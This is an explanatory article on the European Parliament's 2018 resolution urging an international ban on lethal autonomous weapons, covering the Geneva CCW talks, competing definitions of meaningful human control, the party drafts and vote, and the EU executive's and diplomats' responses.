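# The European Parliament's 2018 call for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons

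## What the resolution says and what force it has

On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament, the EU's elected assembly, adopted a resolution urging an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners and newspapers usually call killer robots. The European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an official summary of the decision, gives the vote as 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions. Members wanted the EU's governments to agree on a common position before a UN meeting that November and to work for a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

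Under the resolution's definition, a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if people lack meaningful control over its "critical functions", which are choosing individual targets and attacking them. Most of the dispute is about how to read that definition. Its vocabulary came from years of debate among diplomats, lawyers and campaigners, much of it in Geneva.

### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty. Its aim is to ban or restrict weapons that cause unjustifiable suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), a draft from the centre-right European People's Party. States extend the treaty by adding protocols, each on one kind of weapon, such as the 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind. Since 2017 the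 formal talks on autonomous weapons have taken place in a CCW body, the Group of Governmental Experts.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state present objects. This rule limited what the August 2018 talks, held two weeks before Parliament voted, could achieve. Eighty-eight states took part, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* (2018). Most agreed that people should keep some form of control over weapons and the use of force, but the states could not agree on how to secure it, so they recommended more talks. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, names the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel as the firmest opponents of a ban at that meeting. Any one of them could have blocked a mandate to negotiate.

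Parliament set the deadline because the CCW's parties were due to decide on 23 November what the expert group would do in 2019, and it wanted the EU's 28 governments to arrive with one policy. A united EU could not have overruled the states that objected, but it might have made their refusal harder to defend.

### Critical functions and meaningful human control

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is not an EU body, has used the Red Cross's definition of the critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. Selecting a target includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. Attacking a target means using force to neutralise, damage or destroy it. A drone that flies itself home after losing its radio link is autonomous in its navigation, but not in its critical functions.

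"Meaningful human control" is harder to define. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) relies on a description by Article 36, a British organisation, in which people control when, where and how a weapon is used, what or whom it is used against, and what effects it has. Human Rights Watch adds that this control must extend to individual attacks, not just to an operation as a whole.

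In the Dutch government's view, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe it, commanders exercise control over an attack when they plan the operation. An officer who sends out a munition at noon to search a valley for armoured vehicles may well have controlled the attack, even if the munition finds and strikes one an hour later. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this view gives little help with targets of opportunity, which appear after the planning is over, and they find it deeply problematic where civilians are present. But they also doubt that one strict rule could suit every case, from a weapon searching for targets in a city to a battery firing at incoming rockets.

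Lawyers still disagree about this. Sari (2026) holds that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object the system selects. If that is right, the officer cannot have fully met the duty at noon, when nobody yet knew which vehicle the munition would select.

### Why the resolution binds nobody

The resolution was not a law. Members of Parliament adopted it under Rule 123(2) of their Rules of Procedure, which lets them end a debate on a statement with a resolution. The statement came from Federica Mogherini, then the EU's High Representative for foreign policy. The day before the vote, she told members that the subject was not science fiction (Psaledakis, 2018). The European Parliament's *Tagesordnung der Sitzungswoche vom 10. 13. September 2018* (2018), a German-language agenda for that week's session, places resolutions on such statements outside the legislative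 procedures. They need only a simple majority.

More fundamentally, the resolution has limited force because it concerns the EU's foreign and security policy. The member states decide that policy in the Council, where their ministers meet, and they normally have to be unanimous. Parliament can debate the policy and make recommendations, but it cannot adopt a common position itself or compel the Council to adopt one.

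Two days after the vote, the secretariat of the Council of the European Union issued *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament at its part-session* (2018), a list of 39 acts, 14 legislative and 25 non-legislative. The resolution on autonomous weapons is twelfth among the non-legislative acts, between one on the situation in Hungary and one on relations with the United States. The secretariat invited the Council to "take note" of the whole list and filed the document as an item for ambassadors and ministers to clear without discussion.

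A non-legislative resolution can have legal effect where the EU treaties provide for it. Parliament used its resolution on Hungary to open a procedure against a member state, as the treaties allow, but they give it no comparable right over disarmament policy.

Member states were also far from unanimous, and Parliament was asking them to agree in about ten weeks. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' survey of national positions that September, Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate binding law. France and Germany were proposing a non-binding political declaration, which Germany regarded as a step towards new law and France as the final step. Italy thought existing rules could deal with the concerns, and the Netherlands did not support negotiating new ones.

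### What members asked for

Parliament wanted the common position "as a matter of urgency", and wanted it to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions, "including during deployment". The natural reading of that last phrase rules out the view that careful planning and programming beforehand are enough, which was roughly the Dutch position. Parliament did not define "meaningful", so a government could accept the wording and still dispute how much control it requires.

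Parliament was more specific about the treaty, urging work towards negotiations on "a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems", as Conn quotes it. The kind of declaration France and Germany had in mind would not meet that request, except perhaps as a step towards a treaty.

The resolution contains a duty to keep human control and a ban on a class of weapons. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, grants that these may be two sides of the same coin but argues that they are different ways of approaching the problem. Parliament's definition brings them very close, since a weapon belongs to the banned class exactly when it lacks meaningful human control. The difference still matters to how a ban would work. Members wanted to prevent the development and production of these weapons as well as their use. Yet whether a person controls an attack depends partly on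 how soldiers use the weapon, including where they send it, for how long, and whether anyone can call it off, so a factory inspector could not always tell from the machine alone whether it would be under human control.

Some of the resolution's examples also fit its definition poorly. Parliament noted that an unknown number of countries and companies, some of them publicly funded, were reportedly developing lethal autonomous weapons. These ranged from "missiles capable of selective targeting" to learning machines able to decide whom, when and where to fight. Such learning machines were speculative in 2018, but the missiles are much closer to weapons that armed forces already had. Whether such a missile is under meaningful control depends on what the person launching it must know, which is disputed. The resolution also stated that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons, which is consistent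 only if the missiles in European service don't count as such weapons. This statement was politically useful because it let members present the ban as a preventive measure that would not require any government to scrap weapons.

Members gave several reasons for wanting a ban. A lethal autonomous weapon might malfunction because of badly written code or a cyber-attack by an enemy state or a non-state group. Such weapons could also set off an "unprecedented and uncontrolled arms race". Members thought that machines "cannot make human-like decisions" and that people have to remain accountable for decisions over life and death. Parliament's press release, which the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Killer robot ban* (2018) reproduces in full, puts this last argument near the top.

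Better engineering could weaken some of these reasons by reducing the risk of faulty code and perhaps some of the risk of hacking, but by itself it would do nothing about accountability. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) makes a case against autonomous weapons that is meant to hold even if the machines follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Parliament's argument about accountability, unlike its argument about faulty code, is of the same kind.

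Members also asked the EU to present a single position in international forums and to take advice from academics and civil society. Another clause, on defence funding, referred to a position Parliament had adopted on 13 March 2018. The official online summary wrongly gives the year as 2013.

### The outside sources

The oldest of the main outside sources is Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), submitted to the UN Human Rights Council and dated 9 April. It discusses "lethal autonomous robotics", weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. States took up the report on 30 May 2013, in what Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) describes as their first discussion of fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.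 The University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018) calls Heyns's research one of the resolution's main sources, though the university had some reason to say so because Heyns taught there. Heyns had asked states for a moratorium on development while they worked out what to do, but Parliament went further and wanted a permanent prohibition.

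The other sources came from people who build the technology. In July 2015, artificial intelligence and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", a phrase Parliament later put at the centre of its definition. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) records that over 1,000 researchers had signed by the day of publication, and Parliament put the number at over 3,000. The signatories expressly excluded cruise missiles, so their category looks narrower than the range Parliament described.

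On 21 August 2017, a group of 116 founders of robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN, urging governments to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Parliament cited this letter twice, once among its sources and once in its reasoning. It also cited a pledge by 240 technology organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop, produce or use such weapons. The signatures are good evidence that many specialists were worried, but weaker evidence on the legal and military questions, where roboticists have no special authority.

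### Earlier calls, and what was new

Parliament had asked for much of this before, as members acknowledged in the 2018 resolution. On 27 February 2014, in a resolution on armed drones, they had voted 534 to 49 to call for a ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention". According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, this was Parliament's first call for such a ban. It was no more binding than the 2018 resolution, which also lists among Parliament's earlier positions a recommendation of 7 July 2016 on that year's UN General Assembly and a resolution of 13 December 2017 on the EU's annual human rights report.

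The nearest precedent was a recommendation of 5 July 2018 on the next General Assembly, in which members called for a common position and urgent negotiations to ban "weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* gives the vote as 390 to 103, with 110 abstentions. Ministers received the recommendation routinely. The Council of the European Union's *Liste der A-Punkte* (2018), a list of items for approval without debate, includes all of Parliament's July resolutions as a single entry for 18 September, six days after members had repeated the request.

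The September resolution therefore repeated Parliament's earlier central demand, but attached a date to it. It also changed the test from the absence of human intervention, the 2014 wording, to the absence of meaningful control. The new test is stricter because a soldier who approves every target suggested on a screen, with a second to look at each, has intervened but has arguably controlled very little.

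The resolution dealt only with autonomous weapons, whereas the earlier calls were passages in texts on drones, the UN or human rights. Support rose from 65 per cent of those taking part in July to about 82 per cent in September. But in July members were voting on a whole programme for the General Assembly and could have opposed it or abstained for reasons unrelated to weapons, so the increase does not show that a sixth of the house changed its mind.

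## The case for a ban and the case for caution in Parliament

Members had seven draft resolutions on autonomous weapons to consider in September 2018. Each political group can table its own draft, and groups that agree on enough replace theirs with a joint motion. The Greens and the European People's Party (EPP) each tabled a draft dated 5 September. Both wanted human control over lethal force and a single European policy, but only the Greens wanted a ban.

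### The Greens' case

*Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen*, the Dutch text of the Greens' draft (Bütikofer, Valero et al., 2018), called for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. It also called for preventing the research, development and production of such weapons.

Much of their case was about speed. They expected these weapons to make combat far faster and to set off an arms race, and they repeated the 2017 warning from company founders that wars could unfold too fast for people to grasp. An army whose officers approve every shot will tend to lose to one whose weapons pick targets in milliseconds, so it has a strong reason to take its officers out of the decision too. This could happen even if neither government wanted it. One state's restraint would not solve the problem, which is a good reason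 to ask for a treaty.

The Greens also wanted to act before anyone had the weapons. Reinhard Bütikofer, the draft's first signatory, told members on 11 September that the use of such weapons could "most probably not be limited just to state actors", according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018). Arne Lietz, a German Social Democrat, pointed to the international ban on chemical weapons and argued that Europe should not wait until companies were producing and exporting autonomous weapons. The comparison is limited, because inspectors can recognise a banned chemical more easily than they can tell whether a weapon acted without a human decision.

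Stopping research is the hardest part of the Greens' programme to defend, because software that recognises a vehicle in a camera image is as useful in a self-driving car as in a munition. Neena Gill, a British Labour member, asked in the debate how Europe could act against these weapons without hampering civilian research. The Greens' draft does not answer this question.

Their demand about funding was easier to carry out because the EU controls its own budget and did not need to persuade Russia or the United States. They recalled Parliament's March 2018 position on the EU's new defence industrial programme, particularly its article on which projects the programme could fund, and said Parliament should take a similar line on later programmes. The Greens/EFA group's press release, *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), said more plainly that no money from the European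 Defence Fund should go into research and development of killer robots.

### The EPP's case

In the EPP's draft, Gahler and colleagues first asked for working definitions of lethal autonomous weapons and of meaningful human control, which they thought could help the EU shape international standards. Starting there was reasonable, since a treaty with a careless definition might outlaw equipment that armies already depend on, or outlaw nothing. They also held that the laws of war and human rights law already apply in full to every weapon and its operators. On that view, autonomous weapons would be regulated even without a new treaty. Operators of future systems would need rigorous training in the law and ethics of using them.

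The EPP's members warned that "too many self-imposed restrictions" could make Europe lose its technological edge and possible advantages on future battlefields if other major powers did not accept similar rules. There was some evidence that other powers were moving ahead. Psaledakis reported on the day of the vote that Human Rights Watch had named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as countries moving closer to autonomous weapons, with armed drones as precursors. The Russian news agency TASS had reported in 2017 that the arms maker Kalashnikov had developed an automated weapon.

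Anna Fotyga spoke in the debate for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group that included Poland's Law and Justice party and the British Conservatives. She said independent experts and NATO representatives had recently told Parliament's defence subcommittee that no Western democracy had a lethal weapon free of even remote human control. The danger, she argued, therefore came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which were unlikely to obey international law, and a ban might even become a tool of manipulation. Fotyga did not explain how, but the obvious worry is that democracies would keep to the treaty while their rivals signed it and cheated.

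The Greens could answer this only in part. They were asking for an international treaty, and a restriction that rivals also accept is not self-imposed. But if Russia stayed out, or signed and cheated, the European states that kept their word would be at a disadvantage. The EPP's warning applies even more directly to the funding exclusion, which the EU would adopt regardless of what other countries did.

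Neither side estimated how large the lost advantage would be. Autonomy would clearly help where communications fail or forces must react within seconds, but it may help much less where a commander needs to know in advance what a weapon will hit. By using the phrase "too many", the EPP also conceded that Europe could accept some restrictions, so the disagreement was about which weapons they should cover.

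### Two definitions and two weapons

The EPP would have called a lethal weapon autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to be able, without human interaction, to modify its own built-in logic, disregard its original tasking and modify its rules of engagement. The natural reading of the "and" is that a weapon would need all three abilities. The EPP also defined meaningful control as an operator's ability to change the weapon's task, or end an engagement, to comply with the laws of war.

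A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles until its sensors match something on the ground, such as an armoured vehicle, to a stored profile, and then dives. It selects the target and attacks it. The Greens' test puts it in the banned class unless a person meaningfully intervenes, while the EPP's test does not count it as autonomous, because it follows its operator's instructions and its programming never changes.

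If the officer who launched a munition could redirect it or call off the attack by radio, the EPP would count that as meaningful human control. The Greens might not if the officer had only two seconds to look at a blurred image, though they set no standard either. If the enemy jammed the radio link, the officer would lose the ability to redirect the munition or stop the attack, and human control would no longer be meaningful by the EPP's own account. The munition still wouldn't meet the EPP's separate definition of an autonomous weapon, so a weapon could lack meaningful human control and remain outside the class that the EPP was worried about.

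The EPP's definition has the advantage that an engineer could check a weapon's design against it, without having to establish what an officer knew at a particular time. But hardly any army would order a weapon built to disregard orders, so Europe would lose almost nothing by giving such weapons up. The warning about a lost technological edge therefore has force only if restrictions might extend beyond the EPP's definition to weapons that armies do want. The Greens, meanwhile, feared a machine that selects people to kill while following its instructions.

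Read literally, the Greens' ban would cover the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and their draft contains no exception. When a missile comes in low over the sea, such a gun may have to detect it, track it and fire within seconds, too fast for anyone to approve the shot, so the gun selects and attacks the target without human intervention.

The EPP saw the problem and exempted weapons designed specifically to defend a force's own platforms, troops and population against fast-moving threats such as missiles, munitions and aircraft. This is sensible for missiles. Aircraft are a harder case because some carry people, and the EPP added that human operators should decide whether to engage aircraft with people on board.

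Eugen Freund, an Austrian Social Democrat, said in the debate that missile defences already on the market could destroy incoming missiles without human intervention. People had at least programmed those systems, he said, whereas in the next step a drone would decide alone whether to destroy a target. Programming doesn't separate the two cases, since people program loitering munitions too. A better reason to treat them differently is that a ship's crew knows roughly what its missile-defence gun will shoot at and where, and the target is normally a missile with nobody in it.

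### What each side won and dropped

Six groups agreed on a joint motion: the EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal ALDE, the Greens, the left-wing GUE/NGL and the EFDD, a Eurosceptic group in which Italy's Five Star Movement sat with the UK Independence Party. Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* lists the same six. The European Parliament's *Résolution sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes* (2018), a French version of the official summary, adds the ECR, probably by mistake, since most ECR members abstained on the text. Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's procedures, lists seven separate motions, only one of which was signed by Charles Tannock, a British Conservative in the ECR. The ECR seems to have tabled its own motion and not joined the joint one.

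| | Bütikofer and colleagues (Greens) | Gahler and colleagues (EPP) | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | International ban | No request | Negotiations on a binding ban |
| Deadline for a common position | Before November 2018 | None | Before November 2018 |
| Activities to prevent | Research, development, production | None named | Development, production |
| Test for the weapon | No meaningful human intervention in selecting and attacking targets | Designed to change its own logic and rules and disregard its task | No meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
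| Defences against missiles | Not mentioned | Exempt | Exempt |
| Warning about self-imposed restrictions | No | Yes | No |
| EU defence money | Repeat the March 2018 position for later programmes | No request | Repeat the March 2018 position for later programmes |

The Greens got most of what they wanted, including the treaty, the deadline and the funding clause. The final text also cites the UN report by Christof Heyns and the open letters from researchers and founders, which appear in the Greens' draft but not in the EPP's. The EPP's draft cites only official documents from Parliament, the EU and governments. The Greens lost the call to prevent research, though it partly survives in the funding clause, which extends to the EU's defence research programme.

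The EPP lost its definition, its warning and its training requirement. In return, the other groups accepted the exemption for missile defences and, almost word for word, the EPP's sentence that human oversight is central because people remain accountable for decisions over life and death. They also accepted its statement that EU forces operated no lethal autonomous weapons, but cut the words extending this to the forces of Europe's allies.

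The compromise settled the case of the ship's gun but left the case of the munition over the valley in doubt. An EPP member could vote for the joint text and still believe that a working abort button is enough. The Greens' side contributed the requirement of control "including during deployment", which is difficult to reconcile with a munition that nobody can recall after launch. It is much less clear that the requirement excludes a munition with a radio link.

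### The debate of 11 September

Eleven members spoke. Ana Gomes, for the Socialists, wanted a binding common position that clearly prohibited the development of these weapons. She named the British and French governments as reluctant, cited their Taranis and nEUROn projects, both experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, and wanted the EU's diplomatic service to have political control over such work. Sabine Lösing of GUE/NGL said that Parliament's own negotiator had ignored the majority's will in the talks on the defence industrial programme and that European taxpayers' money would support autonomous weapons as a result, which she called a scandal.

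Fabio Massimo Castaldo, a Five Star member speaking for the EFDD, doubted that the military benefits would outweigh the risks of error, hacking and uncontrolled spread. He also saw no easy way to identify who was responsible for a crime against innocent people. But he stopped slightly short of insisting on a ban, asking for a treaty that would either prohibit the use of the weapons or restrict it almost completely.

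Several supporters of the resolution did not ask for a ban. Norica Nicolai, a Romanian speaking for ALDE, called it unacceptable to let artificial intelligence decide whether a person lives or dies, and asked for a common position. Freund wanted rules against uncontrolled use and wanted moral responsibility to stay with people. Michael Gahler, the first signatory of the EPP's draft, found the idea of killer robots frightening and said weapons must stay under human control. He endorsed Mogherini's consultation of experts and the search for a common position but did not mention a treaty.

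Bogdan Zdrojewski, who opened for the EPP, went further. He said that regulation must not block work on autonomous weapon systems, since this would be bad for European security. He also insisted on human control and clear legal responsibility, and said that a good definition already existed. The president cut him off before he could finish. The next day Zdrojewski voted for a resolution calling for a ban. The two positions do not necessarily conflict, because he may have had in mind autonomous systems that stay under human control, which the resolution permits. But his vote does show that a member could read the text very differently from Gomes or Lösing.

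Gill asked Mogherini how the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service defined meaningful human control, and what type and degree of control they required. Members voted the next day without an agreed definition.

### The vote

No member of the EPP, ALDE or the Greens voted against or abstained, according to the European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2018). Of the 73 members who abstained, 61 were from the ECR, including Fotyga and Tannock. Nine other ECR members voted in favour, four of them Flemish nationalists. Three GUE/NGL members from the Irish party Sinn Féin abstained but later corrected their votes to "for". Such corrections go on record but do not change the result.

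The 47 votes against came from 20 members of the far-right ENF group, 16 members of the EFDD, 10 members without a group and one Socialist. Both the ENF and the EFDD split, largely by national party. Thirteen ENF members voted in favour, including members of Italy's League and Austria's Freedom Party, while the French National Rally voted against. Most of the EFDD's 17 votes in favour came from Five Star, and most of its votes against came from the UK Independence Party.

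Of the eleven members who spoke in the debate, ten voted in favour and Fotyga abstained, so there is little evidence of why others voted against the text. Some may have shared the worry about losing a technological edge. But the UK Independence Party and the National Rally also disliked the idea of a common EU foreign policy, which would have been reason enough to reject a text that demanded one.

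The Greens could have passed the resolution without the EPP, which supplied about 200 of the 566 votes in favour. If all of those votes had gone against it and everyone else had voted as they did, it would still have passed by roughly 370 to 245. But EPP member parties led or had joined many governments, and those governments could more easily have ignored a text carried only by the left and the liberals. Whether the EPP's support was worth leaving out a definition depends on the resolution's purpose. Broad support made it a stronger signal before the Geneva meeting, but the missing definition made it a less precise guide to what diplomats should negotiate.

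The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots read the result as wide cross-party support and urged EU governments to start negotiating a treaty without delay. That reading was fair on the principle of a ban, since members from the far left to parts of the far right had voted for a text demanding a binding prohibition, and the EPP had signed it voluntarily. The roll call is much weaker evidence of which weapons they wanted to prohibit, because it records a single vote on the whole resolution. It cannot show how many members backed the treaty clause, how many cared mainly about the missile exemption, or how many would have voted to ban a loitering munition that its operator could still call off.

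## How the High Representative, the Council and the Commission answered

Parliament received its fullest answer on 11 September 2018, the day before it voted, when High Representative Federica Mogherini opened and closed the debate. She could speak for much of the EU's executive because she chaired the meetings of foreign ministers in the Council and was also a Vice-President of the Commission. She told members that on this subject she "could easily sit on both sides of the Chamber", but she did not call for a ban.

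### Mogherini's four points

Mogherini also led the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, whose *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018) summarises her position in four points. International law, including the laws of war and human rights law, applies to all weapons. Humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable for decisions over life and death. The CCW is the right forum for regulating these weapons. Policy should not hamper civilian research, because the technology also has civilian uses.

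Mogherini spent much of her opening speech on research. She compared the AI researchers who were warning about weapons to the nuclear scientists who opposed nuclear weapons after the Second World War, and said that some AI researchers were refusing to work for the military. She concluded that governments should agree on principles for the military use of AI and set its boundaries, so that scientists could explore freely within them. She wanted these limits partly for the researchers' sake, whereas the Greens had wanted to prevent research on autonomous weapons.

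Mogherini's points closely followed what states had just agreed in Geneva. The Group of Governmental Experts had ended its August session with a first set of possible guiding principles, which she called a first step "after a number of failures". Arne Lietz, the German Social Democrat, called the same talks a failure. Their views were closer than these descriptions suggest, because Mogherini acknowledged that the states had agreed on principles but not on any regulation.

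When Neena Gill asked how the EU defined meaningful human control, the High Representative said only that this was the key element still to be defined. She did not choose between a binding treaty and a political declaration. She wanted governments to settle the content first and hoped that agreement on the instrument would follow. Otherwise, she warned, the result could be "an empty instrument" without the backing of the countries that mattered most.

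### Existing law or a new ban

The EEAS described the EU's position as "reflected in the Resolution". This is partly fair, since Parliament also insisted on human decisions and human accountability. But the four points do not include Parliament's main request, which was for negotiations on a treaty banning the weapons. The EEAS came closest to it when it said that doubts about the weapons' legitimacy call for regulation that "defines the prohibited aspects of such technology". That allows for some prohibition, but the EEAS did not specify what it would cover or whether it should be in a treaty.

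The main question is whether existing law, applied with human control, is enough. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. On the view that these rules are enough, a loitering munition that fails the check is already illegal, and it is unclear why anyone should ban one that passes and can tell an armoured vehicle from a bus more reliably than a tired gunner can. *Contested views?* (Badell and Schmitt, 2022) reports that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States considered existing law sufficient.

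A supporter of a ban can reply that the government that wants the weapon also carries out the check. A more fundamental objection is that even a munition that passes an accuracy test kills without a person deciding on the target. Mogherini seems to concede this in her second point, because if humans must decide on lethal force, a machine that decides alone is unacceptable however accurate it is. But a principle in a speech does not bind governments, and a generous reader could say that the officer who launched the munition at noon had made the decision.

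Mogherini and Parliament were closer on what is acceptable than on whether states should write it into a new treaty. Some members doubted that existing law was adequate. Lietz said current human rights law could not be applied to some technologies, and he wanted to keep those off the market. The German government had taken nearly the opposite view in 2015. According to Badell and Schmitt, it argued that legal reviews would find autonomous weapons unlawful. If it was right, a ban would mainly save states from having to show again, for each new weapon, that it was unlawful.

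Mogherini's worry about an ineffective treaty was reasonable, because a treaty without Russia or the United States would not restrain either of them. But the worry isn't decisive, because members of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines have destroyed tens of millions of mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### What followed in Brussels

The only formal response from the Council of the European Union was a note from its secretariat dated 14 September, which committed ministers to nothing. The Council handled all the texts Parliament adopted that session in this way, so the note does not indicate hostility to this one.

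Neither the Commission nor Mogherini seems to have published a written reply to the resolution. Parltrack lists the motions, the vote and the adopted text but no response from the Commission, though there may be a letter it does not list. On the Commission's behalf, Mogherini's successor, Josep Borrell, later answered a written question that a member had asked in 2020. His reply, *Parliamentary question* (Borrell, 2021), again named the CCW as the right forum and international law as the standard. It referred to human control only in describing the funding rules of the European Defence Fund, and it did not mention the resolution. Borrell also wanted to avoid hampering "research and development" in general, whereas Mogherini had spoken of civilian research, though he may have been abbreviating.

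Mogherini herself followed up mostly through consultation. She had already set up a Global Tech Panel of members from technology companies and think tanks, including some of the experts most vocal about autonomous weapons. It first met in Brussels in June 2018, and the EEAS announced a second meeting in New York that September. Mogherini also planned to raise the subject with defence ministers at one of their next Council meetings. Parliament had asked the EU to take expert advice, but the panel predated the vote, so it was not a response to it. Badell and Schmitt note that the panel continued under Borrell, and that outsiders do not know what it recommended or whether either High Representative acted on its advice.

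On 29 November Mogherini spoke at the annual conference of the European Defence Agency, the EU body that helps governments develop military equipment together. She described an effort to build consensus on "what should and should not be allowed" in autonomous weapons (Mogherini, 2018, *Speech by High Representative/Vice-President Federica Mogherini at the Annual Conference*). She also warned that almost half of global private investment in AI start-ups was going to China, and that Europe must not be less innovative than other powers. The EPP had expressed much the same concern.

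Badell and Schmitt attribute both Mogherini's September statement and this conference to the resolution. They are wrong about the statement, which came before the resolution. The conference came after it, but Mogherini did not mention the resolution in her speech there.

### What EU diplomats said in Geneva

Any change the resolution made to EU policy should show in what the EU's diplomats told other states. The EEAS's *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018) sets out their position on 12 April 2018. On 27 August they gave two statements, both published by the EEAS as *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), one on military applications and the other on which systems count as autonomous weapons. The EEAS's *EU Statement* (2018) gives their address to the CCW's annual meeting on 22 November, ten weeks after Parliament's vote.

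| | 12 April | 27 August | 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on lethal force | Humans "should" make them | Not covered | Humans "must" make them |
| Human control | "Sufficient" and "appropriate" | Over development, deployment and use | "Appropriate", over the entire life cycle |
| Not autonomous weapons | Automated and remotely operated systems | Automated and remotely operated systems | Automated and remotely operated systems |
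| New rules | "Possible options for regulation" | Not covered | "Possible regulatory options" |
| A ban | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The EU's wording on human decisions became firmer, but it is hard to say exactly when. *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), a list of speakers kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, includes an EU statement on the human element on 28 August. Mogherini still used "should" when she described the EU's position at the UN on 11 September, which suggests that the change came later. Parliament may therefore have had some influence, but so may the guiding principles that diplomats were citing by then. The language became softer in one place, where the EU went from wanting to prevent "harmful applications" of military AI in August to wanting to prevent "undesirable" ones in November.

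None of these diplomatic statements contains the phrase "meaningful human control" or refers to critical functions, Parliament's central terms. France had objected in 2016 that "meaningful" was imprecise, according to Badell and Schmitt, and a statement on behalf of all 28 governments needed its consent.

Parliament had exempted the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, and the EU probably did the same by leaving out automated systems. It may have exempted much more, because the diplomats gave no test for telling automated weapons from autonomous ones. A manufacturer could call a loitering munition automated because it only matches sensor data to a stored profile.

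In November, the EU asked for more talks in 2019, leading to recommendations and perhaps an "outcome document", without ruling out any option. The EEAS's *EU General Statement* (2018), from the day before, called human control "essential" and also supported further work on recommendations. A state could accept all of this and still favour a ban later, but the EU was not asking for the negotiations Parliament wanted.

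The EU had asked that the expert group meet for at least as many days as in 2018. The annual meeting instead agreed to continue the talks for less time and without a clear objective, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018). The campaign blamed the rule that decisions be made by consensus.

### Why governments could not agree on a ban

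The EU's diplomats could speak in Geneva only on points that every member state agreed on. A formal common position would have gone further, because the EU treaties require member states to align their national policies with such a position. But adopting one also required unanimity, so the most reluctant government would in effect have determined how far it could go.

In 2018 those limits were narrow. According to Badell and Schmitt, Austria was the only member state that had backed the campaigners' call for a ban from the beginning. It held the Council's rotating presidency that autumn, but this gave it little leverage because Mogherini chaired the foreign ministers' meetings. Slovenia wanted a new CCW protocol to protect human control. Croatia had said in 2015 that a prohibition should not be unthinkable. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Ireland told the August meeting that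 negotiating new law was "premature". Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom did not want any new law.

France and Germany had proposed their political declaration as a compromise between these camps. It might have led to a code of conduct and a committee of technical experts. The EU's delegation in Geneva supported it, hoping that it would unite the member states. The declaration required "sufficient" human control, the same word the EU used that April and Mogherini used in September. But the two governments wanted different things from it. France opposed a preventive ban because it thought the technology was too immature for anyone to judge whether it could comply with the law. Germany told the UN General Assembly in 2018 that it was open to a ban. They could agree on a declaration only because it left open what would come next, which Parliament was asking governments to decide.

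Several governments therefore had reason to refuse a common position on a ban. Some supporters of a ban did not want the EU to speak for them either. In 2020 the EU delegation hoped to submit a joint commentary on the guiding principles, but Austria opposed it. Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland and Luxembourg preferred to work with Brazil, Chile, Mexico and New Zealand. Diplomats told Badell and Schmitt that an EU label would have aroused mistrust among other regional groups.

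Parliament had assumed that a common European position would help to bring about a treaty. But Austria would have had to accept a text that France could also sign, so it could argue for a ban more freely without a common position.

Belgium is an example of a parliament influencing a government that answers to it. Belgian members of parliament asked the government in 2018 to work for a binding ban. In September of that year the campaign complained that the government was ignoring such calls, but by 2020 Belgium had joined the group of countries favouring a ban. Badell and Schmitt consider it the member state where campaigners had most success in shaping national policy. The European Parliament had no comparable power over the governments that decide EU foreign policy.

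### The common position after 2018

Badell and Schmitt found that the EU had no formal common position up to May 2021, when their research ended. They also concluded that the resolution had not shaped the work of the EU delegation or the national missions in Geneva. They based this on only seven interviews, but the EU's statements from 2018 mostly support it.

European governments disagreed over a treaty, but PAX's *Convergence?* (2019), a survey of their positions, found that they all accepted a "red line" beyond which more autonomy in weapons was unacceptable. Most also saw an urgent need for concrete policy. The governments had not yet specified how much human control, and what kind, would keep a weapon from crossing that line.

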